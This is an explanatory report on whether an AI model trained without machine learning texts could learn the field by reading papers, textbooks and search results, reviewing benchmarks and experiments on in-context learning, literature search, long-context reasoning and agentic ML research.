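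In April 2026 the team was training a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. It also estimated that it could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Neither model seems to have appeared by early December. In mid-September Levine and colleagues still listed the GPT-3-level model as a plan on their website, and *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark from that month of how well language models represent the past, tested the 13-billion-weight Talkie. The next largest vintage model listed in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) has 7.24 billion weights. So the evidence on learning to program from nothing comes from models that would be weak by current standards even if they had been trained on the whole web.

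### One grammar book

Translation experiments test this with stronger models and better teaching material. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) describes Kalamang as a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts but a good reference grammar. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark around it, called Machine Translation from One Book. They gave language models material from the 500-page grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences.

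The first results suggested that a model could learn a language by reading a textbook. The usual measure, chrF, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its short sequences of characters with those in a correct translation. According to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), the original study reached 45.8 from English into Kalamang, using workarounds because the models could not fit the whole book into their contexts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had room for it, scored 59.1, better than a person who had learned from the same materials.

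In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the book helped with translation. They gave its translated examples, which make up less than a fifth of the text, and its grammar explanations separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model. Their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because they used a version of chrF that also measures word order.

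| Material in the context | Length in tokens | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more translated sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more translated sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

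Nearly all the benefit came from the examples. Adding 81,000 tokens of explanation did not improve translation into English. It added 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang, but the difference shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues set out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word gloss for each. They also found that they could predict the scores from the share of the test's words that appeared in the context. This probably explains why the explanations were better than nothing, since they mention Kalamang words too. For translation into Kalamang, five well-chosen examples for each word of the sentence, about 800 tokens in all, scored 38.9, which was better than the whole book.

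The model could make some use of grammar on two other tasks, telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones and labeling the parts of words. It did best on both with the translated examples plus a compact list of the language's features, such as its word order. The list improved accuracy by up to three percentage points on the scrambled sentences and by less than one on the labels. Aycock and colleagues conclude that grammatical knowledge can help if it is in a useful form and suits the task.

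A machine learning textbook may be more useful than this grammar, because the grammar describes Kalamang for linguists, while textbooks are meant to teach and usually contain exercises. Gemini 1.5 Flash was also a small, fast model even by 2024 standards, and it answered without the long reasoning that current models do first.

Later work suggests that developers can teach models to use reference material better. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to translate 11 languages and dialects with help from dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and passages of grammar. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and training favours the ones that score well. They then tested the models on five unrelated languages left out of this training, including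 Kalamang.

The average score of one model with 4 billion weights rose from 18 to 27 on the five new languages, and its score on Kalamang rose from 26 to 35. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations raised the Kalamang score slightly, but lowered the scores on the other four languages from between 15 and 18 to about 6 or less. The model had apparently learned the training languages instead of how to use a dictionary.

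Aycock and colleagues count one of the five languages, Guarani, among those that models have already seen a little of, so the reinforcement learning may have brought out some existing knowledge. The Kalamang result is less open to this objection. It suggests that using reference material is a skill separate from knowledge of any one subject. Training a model to work with legal or medical documents could therefore also make it better at learning machine learning from a textbook, even if the developer had filtered machine learning out of its training data.

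### Invented rules and programming languages

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading models on material they could not have learned in training. Their benchmark, CL-bench, came out in February 2026 and has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, each a document or set of documents. Experts made up some of the material, such as the legal system of an imaginary country or a programming language with its own syntax. They also altered real documents and used obscure or very recent ones. The input for a task averaged about 10,000 tokens and contained all the new information the task required. Without the context, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

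With the context, the ten models solved 17.2% on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, at 23.7%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. All ten models date from 2025, and the leading models of December 2026 are much stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to what is possible now.

The scoring was also very strict, because each task had an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements and an answer had to meet all of them. If a model met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks (0.92 to the power 16.6 is 0.25). One misunderstanding can break several requirements at once, so GPT-5.1, which solved 23.7% of the tasks, probably met fewer than 92% of the requirements, but still far more than 23.7%. Some requirements, such as those about format, had little to do with understanding, and about 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers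 broke a format instruction.

The models were better at applying written rules than at finding rules in data. On laws and technical regulations, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. On unfamiliar mathematical systems, most solved less than 15%. On tasks that required finding a pattern in records or reasoning about a simulated environment, the models solved about 12% on average, although GPT-5.1 solved 31% of those with experimental data.

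Dou and colleagues group invented programming languages with games, mathematical systems and technical standards, and models scored between 13.8% and 23.7% on the whole group. In a similar task from another part of the benchmark, the context was a manual for software that controls a fictional fleet of delivery drones, and the model had to turn a user's request into a short program using only the functions in the manual. The user asked for an urgent delivery and told the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that did not exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro detected this and refused, but the program it offered instead left out the required airspace request and did not specify which drone should fly or where.

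A careless programmer might make these mistakes, but Talkie could not have got far enough in the task to make them. Gemini had already learned what a function is and how to call one, so it only had to learn this system's names and rules. It might have corrected some of its mistakes if it could have run the program and read the error messages, but CL-bench graded only the written answers.

All the models did worse as the input got longer, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer, however, raised its score from 21.2% to 23.7%. GPT-5.1 overlooked something in the context in 55% of its failed answers and misapplied something in 62%, with many answers doing both.

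### How much would an ML-filtered model be missing?

An ML-filtered model would be much closer to Gemini with the drone manual than to Talkie with Python. It would still know mathematics and programming, so it could recognise gradient descent as a numerical method for making a quantity smaller, and a training run as a loop that calls a library. Transformers, fine-tuning, tokens and the field's standard benchmarks would be new to it, but people can explain them all in terms of mathematics and programming.

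The number of new ideas still matters, because a reader who misunderstands one is likely to misread the next. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 95% chance of grasping each new idea. It would grasp three in a row 86% of the time, but 20 in a row only 36% of the time. This is why a research paper would be a bad place to start. A paper on Muon takes dozens of ideas for granted, while a textbook introduces them a few at a time. An agent could read the textbook first and keep notes, though the CL-bench results suggest that it would miss more as its context filled up.

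Explanations seem to work well when a model already knows the words in them. The small models that Zhao and colleagues tested could still program, and a plain-language explanation of a missing algorithm greatly improved the results of the two that reason at length. The model given the Kalamang grammar knew none of the language's words, and the grammar's explanations hardly helped. An ML-filtered model would be closer to the first case, provided the filter had left its vocabulary intact.

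Even if the model learned little from explanations, it would have plenty of examples. A public code repository pairs the description of a method with a program that carries it out, much as the grammar pairs Kalamang sentences with English ones. Talkie, which had no knowledge of computer programs, could sometimes make a small correct change to one. A strong model that knows Python should be able to make much larger changes to a working training script, and much everyday machine learning work consists of such changes.

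Research also involves interpreting results. A textbook would probably help less with this, because it is closer to the CL-bench tasks that were hardest for models. No one appears to have given a strong filtered model a textbook on its missing subject and tested it on problems that each draw on several chapters.

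## How much of the machine learning literature can an agent find and read while it works?

Even if a model could learn machine learning by reading, it would first have to find the right texts among millions. An agent writes a query, a search engine ranks documents against it, and the agent reads the most promising ones, follows their citations, and takes notes, which it carries into a new context when the old one fills up. An ML-filtered model would have to do this without the shortcuts that a model that knows the field can take at every step.

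### Searching without the names

To improve a language model's optimiser, a model with ordinary training might start by searching for "Muon learning rate". An ML-filtered model would have to describe what it was looking for, and a search for "faster ways to minimise an error with many parameters" might return decades of work on numerical analysis before anything about neural networks.

Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, measured how much a language model's missing knowledge harms its searches. They had models add keywords or a draft answer to each query, then compared queries the models could answer with queries they could not. With GPT-3.5 and a keyword search engine, adding a draft answer to web queries raised the quality of the top ten results by 5.2 points out of 100 when the model knew the answer, and lowered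 it by 0.6 when it didn't. Of the methods tested, rewording the query suffered least from missing knowledge, probably because it requires less knowledge.

These models were weak by current standards, and they wrote each query without seeing any results. An agent can learn the field's vocabulary from its first results and search again, so an ML-filtered model that doesn't know the names might need only a few extra searches. Judging which of the new names matter would be harder.

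Even with ordinary training, current agents are not very good at finding the papers a project needs. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took 207 recent computer science papers, most of them from AI conferences, and asked their lead authors which earlier papers had advanced the project or could have done. It then gave search systems each project's research question as it stood at the start, with a library of 191,000 earlier papers, and measured what share of the authors' choices appeared in the top 20 results. The best system without an agent found 48%. Agents that used a similar system as a tool found at most 42%, and one built on Claude Fable 5.1 found 51%, even though Fable may have seen the finished papers in training.

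The best systems were embedding retrievers, which turn the query and each paper into lists of numbers and rank the papers by how close their numbers are to the query's. They can match a description to a paper that uses different words. On the projects' central questions, the best embedding retriever found 39% of the papers, compared with 23% for keyword search. Such a retriever should help an ML-filtered model because it is a separate model, probably trained on unfiltered text, and could partly translate a plain description into the field's terms.

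Kim and colleagues also tested agents that could only search titles and abstracts for exact text, which works best when the agent can guess a paper's wording. On the central questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 6% of the papers this way and 37% with an embedding retriever. Fable 5.1 found about half with either method. Fable is a much stronger model, but some of its advantage probably came from knowledge of the field, which an ML-filtered model would lack. In another test, Gemini 3.7 Flash was given only the finished paper's title and abstract and named 31% of the papers from memory, while an ML-filtered model would be able to name almost none.

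Letting an agent read beyond the abstracts changed the share of papers it found by at most four percentage points. Kim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is "knowing what to search for", because the agents seemed to understand what they had found.

In *Inspire*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents 476 computer science problems with the solutions removed and asked for the ten most useful earlier papers. They scored each list from 0 to 1 against the works cited by a later paper on the problem. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 0.284. With perfect selection and ordering of everything its searches returned, it would have scored 0.480, so the largest loss, 0.520, came from papers that never appeared in its results. It lost another 0.094 by leaving out useful papers it had seen and 0.102 by ordering its choices poorly. It found at least one of the cited papers for 72% of the problems,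 but three or more for only 32% of the problems that had at least three.

These scores may understate how useful the searches were, because a paper that one project didn't use could still have led to a good solution. People also disagree about which papers matter. In a small check on a single paper, Kim and colleagues found that coauthors picked only 43% to 60% of the first author's choices.

Training can improve a model's searches. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a small open-weight model on successful searches for earlier problems, and its score on new ones rose from 0.082 to 0.166. The training problems came from computer science, so the model may have learned about the field as well as about searching. A developer could instead train an ML-filtered model on searches in chemistry or economics, but no one seems to have tested how well the skill would transfer to machine learning.

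Agents do far better when the question specifies what counts as an answer. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and 94.2% on DeepSearchQA, which asks for complete lists. These scores suggest that the hard part for an ML-filtered model would be discovering that Muon exists and is worth trying. Once it had the name, it should be able to find the paper, the code and the follow-up work fairly easily.

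### Citations, surveys and textbooks

Following citations is a good way to search without knowing which names to look for, because each reference list supplies more names. In a worked example from *ScholarQuest* (2026), an agent called PaperScout looked for papers on using deep reinforcement learning to summarise videos. Its first four searches found 9 of the 11 relevant papers, and it found the last two by following references from papers it already had. Two other agents found 8 and 7 of the papers.

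However, a reference list does not show which entries a newcomer has to read. A researcher can skip most of them because they are familiar or cited only out of courtesy. An ML-filtered model would recognise none of them, and might spend as long on a paper mentioned in passing as on the one that introduced the method.

A good survey solves much of this problem, since an expert has already chosen the papers and grouped them by subject. Agents can't yet do this well for themselves. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that agents found on a subject with those that experts had cited in surveys of it. The best agent in the main test found 21% of the cited papers, and newer agents found at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers.

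Kim and colleagues measured how much a ready-made list could help by giving an agent the bibliography of the finished paper. On the central questions, the share of useful papers the agent found rose from 39% to 74%. A survey would help less, because this bibliography came from the project itself and contained 95% of the right answers. On narrower questions, the share rose only from 47% to 57%, because the finished paper's authors had never cited 44% of the papers they judged useful.

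A developer or user can also prepare a library in advance. In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) selected 297 papers by hand for a group of agents that designed new language model architectures. They also attached code to the papers and recorded which papers cited which. The agents could search arXiv and the wider web as well. An ML-filtered model with such a library would rely on the judgement of the people who chose the papers, and choosing papers is the part of literature search that agents find hardest.

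### What the reading would cost

Suppose that a reader needs four other papers to understand a paper on Muon, that each of those needs four more, and so on to a depth of three. The total is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 papers, or 1.275 million tokens at an assumed 15,000 tokens each. Reading them all once would cost $10.20 at the $8 per million input tokens listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, or $12.75 at the $10 per million listed on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page.

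The 85 papers would not fit into one context, because GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, or 61 papers. The input price on AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* price list doubles to $20 per million tokens for contexts longer than 272,000 tokens, which is about 18 papers.

But 85 is probably too many, because papers in the same field build on the same earlier work. If half the prerequisites of every paper after the first are already on the list, each of those papers adds two new ones instead of four, and the total falls to 1 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 29. Alternatively, a textbook could replace the 64 papers in the bottom layer of the original count. At 600 tokens a page, a 500-page book is 300,000 tokens long.

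For comparison, arXiv passed 3 million papers in all fields in 2026, and it gains tens of thousands of machine learning papers a year. The last row of the table is based on an assumed 50,000 a year.

| Reading matter | Tokens | Cost of one reading at $8 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 29 papers, with shared prerequisites | 435,000 | $3.48 |
| One textbook and 21 papers | 615,000 | $4.92 |
| 85 papers, with no overlap | 1.275 million | $10.20 |
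| A library of 297 papers | 4.455 million | $35.64 |
| All machine learning papers from one year | 750 million | $6,000 |

Rereading can cost more than the first reading. Whenever an agent calls a tool, the provider charges for the whole context again. If the agent keeps the 29 papers in its context through 200 more tool calls, the model processes another 87 million tokens, which would cost $696 at the full price. Providers keep a processed copy of the text, called a cache, and charge much less for reusing it. Fable 5.2's rate for cached text is $0.20 per million tokens, so the 200 calls would cost $17.40, which is still five times as much as the first reading.

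The cache also expires. Anthropic's rate card for its 5.1 models lists storage for five minutes or an hour, and storing text for the shorter period costs 1.25 times the input price. If Fable 5.2 has the same ratio, an agent that waits several hours for a training run would pay $4.35 to load its 29 papers again. Reasoning is billed as output, at $40 per million tokens, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning about each of the 85 papers would add $34.

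These sums wouldn't deter a company, or even most individuals. Having a model read every machine learning paper from a year would cost an AI developer $6,000, or $3,000 with the batch discount on Anthropic's rate card. But the model would have to read the papers in separate contexts. If it wrote a 1,000-token summary of each one, the summaries would total 50 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context 50 times. Someone would still have to decide which summaries belonged together and what they implied for the optimiser.

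### Reasoning over very long contexts

Fitting 60 papers in context only helps if the model can connect what is in them. To judge whether Muon beats AdamW, for example, it might have to compare a dozen experiments and notice that two of them used different amounts of data.

Models from 2025 were much worse at finding and using information in long contexts. *CorpusQA* (2026) tested questions whose answers depend on a whole collection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80 with 128,000 tokens and 51 with a million. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models and found that extending the maximum input length from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered their overall scores by 24% on average. The losses varied a lot between skills. GPT-5.2's score fell from 88 to 47 for finding passages and from 75 to 31 for question answering, but it still scored 98 on learning a task from examples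 in the context.

Some newer models can find a passage almost anywhere in their context. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on picking out one of eight similar passages in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. These models do less well when the answer requires several steps. In June 2026 Anthropic published results on GraphWalks, a test that fills the context with a network of links between random codes. In one version, the model must find the codes that link directly to a given one. In the other, it must find all the codes a certain number of steps away, which is rather like tracing citations.

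| Task and model | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links, Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Several steps, Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Direct links, GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 |
| Several steps, GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models from earlier in 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The leading models did well on the easier tasks at 128,000 tokens or more, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. Comparing evidence from dozens of papers is probably more like the harder tasks.

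Performance holds up better on programming tasks. In a test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model rebuilt programs from their documentation and a compiled copy, using up to a million tokens per session. The rebuilt programs passed 87.6% of the hidden tests. A model can check whether it has remembered something correctly by running its program, but it can't check a summary of the literature this way.

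Long contexts also make models more likely to invent things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most also became more likely to answer questions about things that were not in the documents. A model with ordinary training might notice that it had made up an optimiser, but an ML-filtered model would have to go back to the source because it would have no knowledge of its own to check against.

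### Notes and shared memory

If an agent writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each of the 85 papers, the notes total 85,000 tokens, which fit easily into one context and cost $3.40 to write. But the agent may leave out something important. Someone who has trained models knows to write down the learning rate schedule, while a newcomer may record the headline result and skip the appendix. An ML-filtered model would take better notes on a second reading, once it had learned what matters, so it should keep a link to each paper.

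Agents can also summarise their own work automatically when the context fills up, a method called compaction. In the BrowseComp test, Anthropic triggered compaction at 200,000 tokens and allowed up to 10 million tokens per question, so the agent could work through far more text than its context could hold. But repeated compaction tends to lose detail, because each new summary draws partly on the last one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post describes a new way for its coding agent, Codex, to preserve and retrieve earlier context instead.

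How an agent retains its earlier work can greatly affect its performance. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules, and 99.9% at lower cost with a setup that kept its reasoning between requests and used compaction. An agent learning a field from papers also has to build on earlier conclusions, though it gets much less feedback than one playing a game.

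*AgentLongBench* (2026) found that models that kept the full history in their own context usually did better than the same models with a separate memory system attached. One memory system had a small lead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as the history grew. This suggests that an agent should keep the original text in its context while it fits and use notes when it doesn't.

Several agents can divide the reading. Anthropic's best score on BrowseComp, 93.3%, came from a lead agent that sent questions to other agents and exchanged messages with them. A team of ten agents with equal roles worked 2.7 times as fast as a single agent and scored 4.2 percentage points higher, but used more tokens. Agents that kept their context throughout a problem used fewer tokens than agents created for each part of it, probably because each new agent had to catch up.

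Agents can also reuse notes after a project ends. Once one group of agents has read the 85 papers, any later agent can load the 85,000 tokens of notes for $0.68, and people or an unfiltered model could correct the notes first. An ML-filtered model would then have to learn the field only once for all its copies, but every copy would also pick up any mistake left in the notes, and none would know from training that it was wrong.

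## Does access to papers and code make agents better at machine learning research?

An agent can read dozens of machine learning papers for a few dollars, but it is less clear whether reading them improves its research. Few experiments have run the same agent on the same task with and without the literature, and the clearest found a modest benefit. All the agents also ran on models whose ordinary training had already covered a great deal of machine learning.

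### A research system with and without its library

Cheng and colleagues' library of 297 papers is part of Genesys, a system of agents that designs new language model architectures. Genesys starts from five designs by human researchers, including the transformer and Mamba2, a newer alternative. One agent picks an earlier design, looks up related papers and their code, and proposes a change to part of the design. A second agent reviews the proposal and compares it with past ones to check that it is new. If the proposal passes, other agents write the code piece by piece, and a program checks that each piece runs and that the model can learn. Genesys then trains the new model and records its results, which influence which designs it builds on next. It fully tested 1,062 designs, in models with 14 million to 350 million weights.

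Each design's fitness is its average score over a set of benchmarks and model sizes. To find out which parts of the system mattered, Cheng and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how much average fitness rose over the first 300 designs.

| Version of Genesys | Rise in average fitness (points) | Best fitness | Error rate when testing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.10 | 61.0 | 8.6% |
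| No literature | 3.37 | 60.3 | 7.7% |
| No experimental results | 2.20 | 60.3 | 27.3% |
| Builds only on the five starting designs | 0.01 | 59.5 | 21.1% |
| The same, but can read its own earlier designs | 2.81 | 60.7 | 23.7% |

The system lost 0.73 points, or 18% of its improvement, without the literature, and 1.90 points, or 46%, without experimental results. Progress was also less steady without the literature, although the code had slightly fewer errors, perhaps because the agents attempted less ambitious changes. Each result seems to come from a single run, so the 0.73-point loss could be partly luck.

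The last two rows suggest that the agents benefited from reading their own earlier work. A version that could build only on the five starting designs hardly improved, partly because every new design was one step away from the same five. When the agents could consult their own earlier designs as background, average fitness rose by 2.81 points. This fits the idea that a team of agents with good shared notes would need published papers less as a project went on.

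However, the version without literature still had working code for five published architectures, and the language models behind the agents had presumably been trained on text about many more. Removing the literature therefore mostly removed information the models had probably already learned. An ML-filtered model without the literature would lack that prior knowledge too.

The library may have affected what the designs looked like more than how well they performed. Among the five best designs, HMamba adds a hierarchical structure from earlier papers to Mamba2, and HippoVQ adapts a published way of compressing a model's memory of a sequence. With 350 million weights, the best new design averaged 61.81 on nine benchmarks, compared with 61.78 for the ordinary transformer. The other four averaged between 59.05 and 60.61, below both the transformer and Mamba2. So with access to papers, code and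 experiments, the agents roughly matched the designs they started from.

### Searching for a better method

Web search seems to help more when the task is to choose a good existing method. In *MLE-STAR*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built an agent for Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. The agent searches the web for four models that suit the task and collects example code for each. It trains all four and merges the best ones into a first solution. It then switches off parts of this solution to see which matters most, tries several improvements to that part, and repeats the process. Finally, it combines the solutions from parallel runs.

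The team tested MLE-STAR on 22 of the easier competitions in MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past Kaggle contests, with three attempts at each. They compared it with AIDE, an earlier agent that relies on its model's existing knowledge. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, AIDE won a medal in 25.8% of attempts and MLE-STAR in 43.9%. MLE-STAR also took slightly less time on average, so running time doesn't explain its higher medal rate. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, MLE-STAR won medals in 63.6% of attempts.

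These results do not isolate the effect of search, because MLE-STAR also improves and combines its solutions differently from AIDE. Without the final combining step, MLE-STAR won medals in 37.9% of attempts, 12 percentage points more than AIDE. That difference is about one and a half standard errors, which is fairly weak evidence, and it could come from either the search or the step-by-step improvements. Nam and colleagues do not report results for a version that removes only the search, which would have separated the two effects.

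Search may have helped mainly by getting Gemini 2.0 Flash to use methods it had already learned in training instead of its default choices. In image competitions, AIDE mostly used ResNet, a neural network from 2015, while MLE-STAR mostly used EfficientNet and vision transformers, from 2019 and 2021. MLE-STAR won medals in 37% of these competitions and AIDE in 26%. Gemini's training data almost certainly covered all of these networks. The model also suggested logistic regression, a simple statistical method, for a contest on recognising abusive comments, even though language models do much better at that task.

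For an ML-filtered model, search would have to supply the method as well as suggest it. In a small demonstration closer to this case, Nam and colleagues gave the agent a description and example code for RealMLP, a neural network for tabular data that its search had not found, and the agent added RealMLP to its solution. But the example code only imports RealMLP from a software library, sets a few options and trains it. A model that knew Python could copy these lines without understanding how RealMLP works, so the demonstration is poor evidence of learning. It is also a reason to think an ML-filtered model could do some of this work.

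Nam and colleagues also compared search with a library prepared by people. They tested MLE-STAR against DS-Agent, which draws on a collection of past solutions, mostly from Kaggle. When both agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR did better on all four of the tabular-data contests tested. The difference may again come from the way MLE-STAR improves its programs, but the result suggests that an agent can do without a hand-picked library when the task is this well defined.

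The agent made some mistakes that its search results did not prevent. In a contest about passengers on a fictional spaceship, it built one of its inputs from the answer it was supposed to predict. Its accuracy on the data it used to check its work rose from 82% to 87%, but its accuracy on the real test fell from 80% to 73%. This is called data leakage, and experienced practitioners know to look for it. To avoid it, the team wrote instructions for a separate checking step in MLE-STAR. An ML-filtered model running inside MLE-STAR would benefit from those instructions without having to find a paper about leakage.

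Scores on MLE-bench have since risen a lot. *AI R&D Automation*, a summary of progress on research benchmarks, lists 16.9% for OpenAI's o1 when the benchmark came out and 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3 in February 2026, on all 75 contests. The Gemini 3 score is slightly higher than MLE-STAR's on the 22 easier contests. The increase comes from both better models and better agent software, so it does not show how much search contributed. But models with ordinary training have become much better at this kind of work, which leaves less room for reading to improve scores and makes its effect harder to measure.

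### Remembering a method and inventing one

An experiment without internet access gives an idea of how far models can get from memory. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models in the summer of 2026. The task was essentially to improve the optimiser of a small language model, with 124 million weights, so that it reached a fixed error in as few training steps as possible. The agents started with a script that used the Muon optimiser and needed 3,290 steps. People had already reduced this to 2,600, and the agents knew that a better method existed but not what it was. Each agent had eight powerful graphics chips, and the longest runs lasted more than a week.

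Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps and closing 82% of the gap between the starting script and the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%, while the weakest models with a valid result closed less than 10%. No agent found a fundamentally new method. All the changes that worked resembled published ones, such as limiting the size of each update and averaging the weights near the end of training. Prime Intellect reports that almost every model found the same successful ideas.

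Almost every model produced these ideas without any papers to read, most likely because it had learned them in training. Filtering would remove that knowledge, so an ML-filtered model would have to find the ideas by reading, by experiment, or by reasoning from numerical analysis. Reading would probably be enough for the ideas themselves, because a few pages could list all of them.

The models differed more in the quality of their experiments than in their ideas. Weaker models rejected an idea after one unlucky run, or blamed it for failures caused by their own bugs. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results, and retested old ideas after changing something else. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. All 18 models had presumably read advice about repeating experiments, so access to the advice doesn't guarantee that a model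 will follow it.

Prime Intellect thought the agents in its earlier, similar experiments might have struggled to come up with new ideas because they paid too much attention to changes other people had proposed. This was one reason it cut off internet access. If that explanation is right, reading the literature can narrow an agent's search. But newer models also replaced the old ones between the two experiments, so any difference in results can't be attributed to internet access alone. Copying may also be a good strategy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research experiments, lists an earlier Prime Intellect project in which agents beat the human baseline. If those agents could see what people had already tried, starting from the best existing result may have helped them more than it limited them.

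Tuning an optimiser is only one part of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen reports early evidence from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, which suggests that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development.

To find out how much models depend on remembered literature, researchers could compare older models that have not seen a method with newer ones that have. But the newer models would also be more capable in general, so they might do better even if they had never seen the method. To separate the effect of knowing the method from that of general capability, researchers could also give the older models a description of the method and measure how much they improve, and test the newer models on a method published after their training data ended.

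### Implementing a method and choosing a question

Agents are much better at making research ideas work than at deciding which ideas to try. *AI R&D Automation* reports that scores on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published studies from their code and data, rose from 21.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in September 2024 to 95.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Because the original code is provided, most of the work is installing software, running programs and reading their output. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. An ML-filtered model would probably keep most of these general programming skills.

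New research code is harder, even for agents inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. These agents could presumably read much of OpenAI's own code, so even good documents do not make all the engineering easy. The trend is hard to interpret because OpenAI's researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

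OpenAI staff gave people most of the credit for the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian news site iXBT. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all of them. Some pre-training researchers had developed solutions together with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Staff also thought they were better than the models at judging which directions were promising, but one doubted this would last long.

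A few papers can be enough for an agent to produce something that looks like research. The machine learning researcher Colin Raffel described his own attempts in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026), a June 2026 blog post that argues for new kinds of journal. He gave a coding agent a few "seed papers" and a general outline of how research works, from coming up with an idea to writing it up. After a few hours on a machine with GPUs, the agent produced a plausible submission.

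This is an informal observation, and Raffel did not say what the agent produced without the papers. He also chose the papers himself, which spared the agent the hardest part of searching the literature and pointed it towards a subject. The materials he describes would be very easy to give to an ML-filtered model, but it is unclear whether that model could follow the papers. By "plausible" Raffel also meant something quite modest, since he judged the work of such agents to be at the level of a workshop, where standards are lower than at a main conference.

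Kirgis and colleagues set a higher standard in the trial whose mixed outcome R&D World reported, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an agent, and asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differed from the data it was meant for. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online.

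The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for GPUs, and full access to the web. People had to fix one bug in the agent software, but the agents did the rest of the engineering without help. They repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. Reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The literature does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents gave up on these hypotheses after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then concluded that no such detector could work,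 which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

The agents could also send drafts to another agent for review, and its reviews found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. If an agent can't act on a specific criticism of its own paper, a general textbook on experimental design would probably not help it much.

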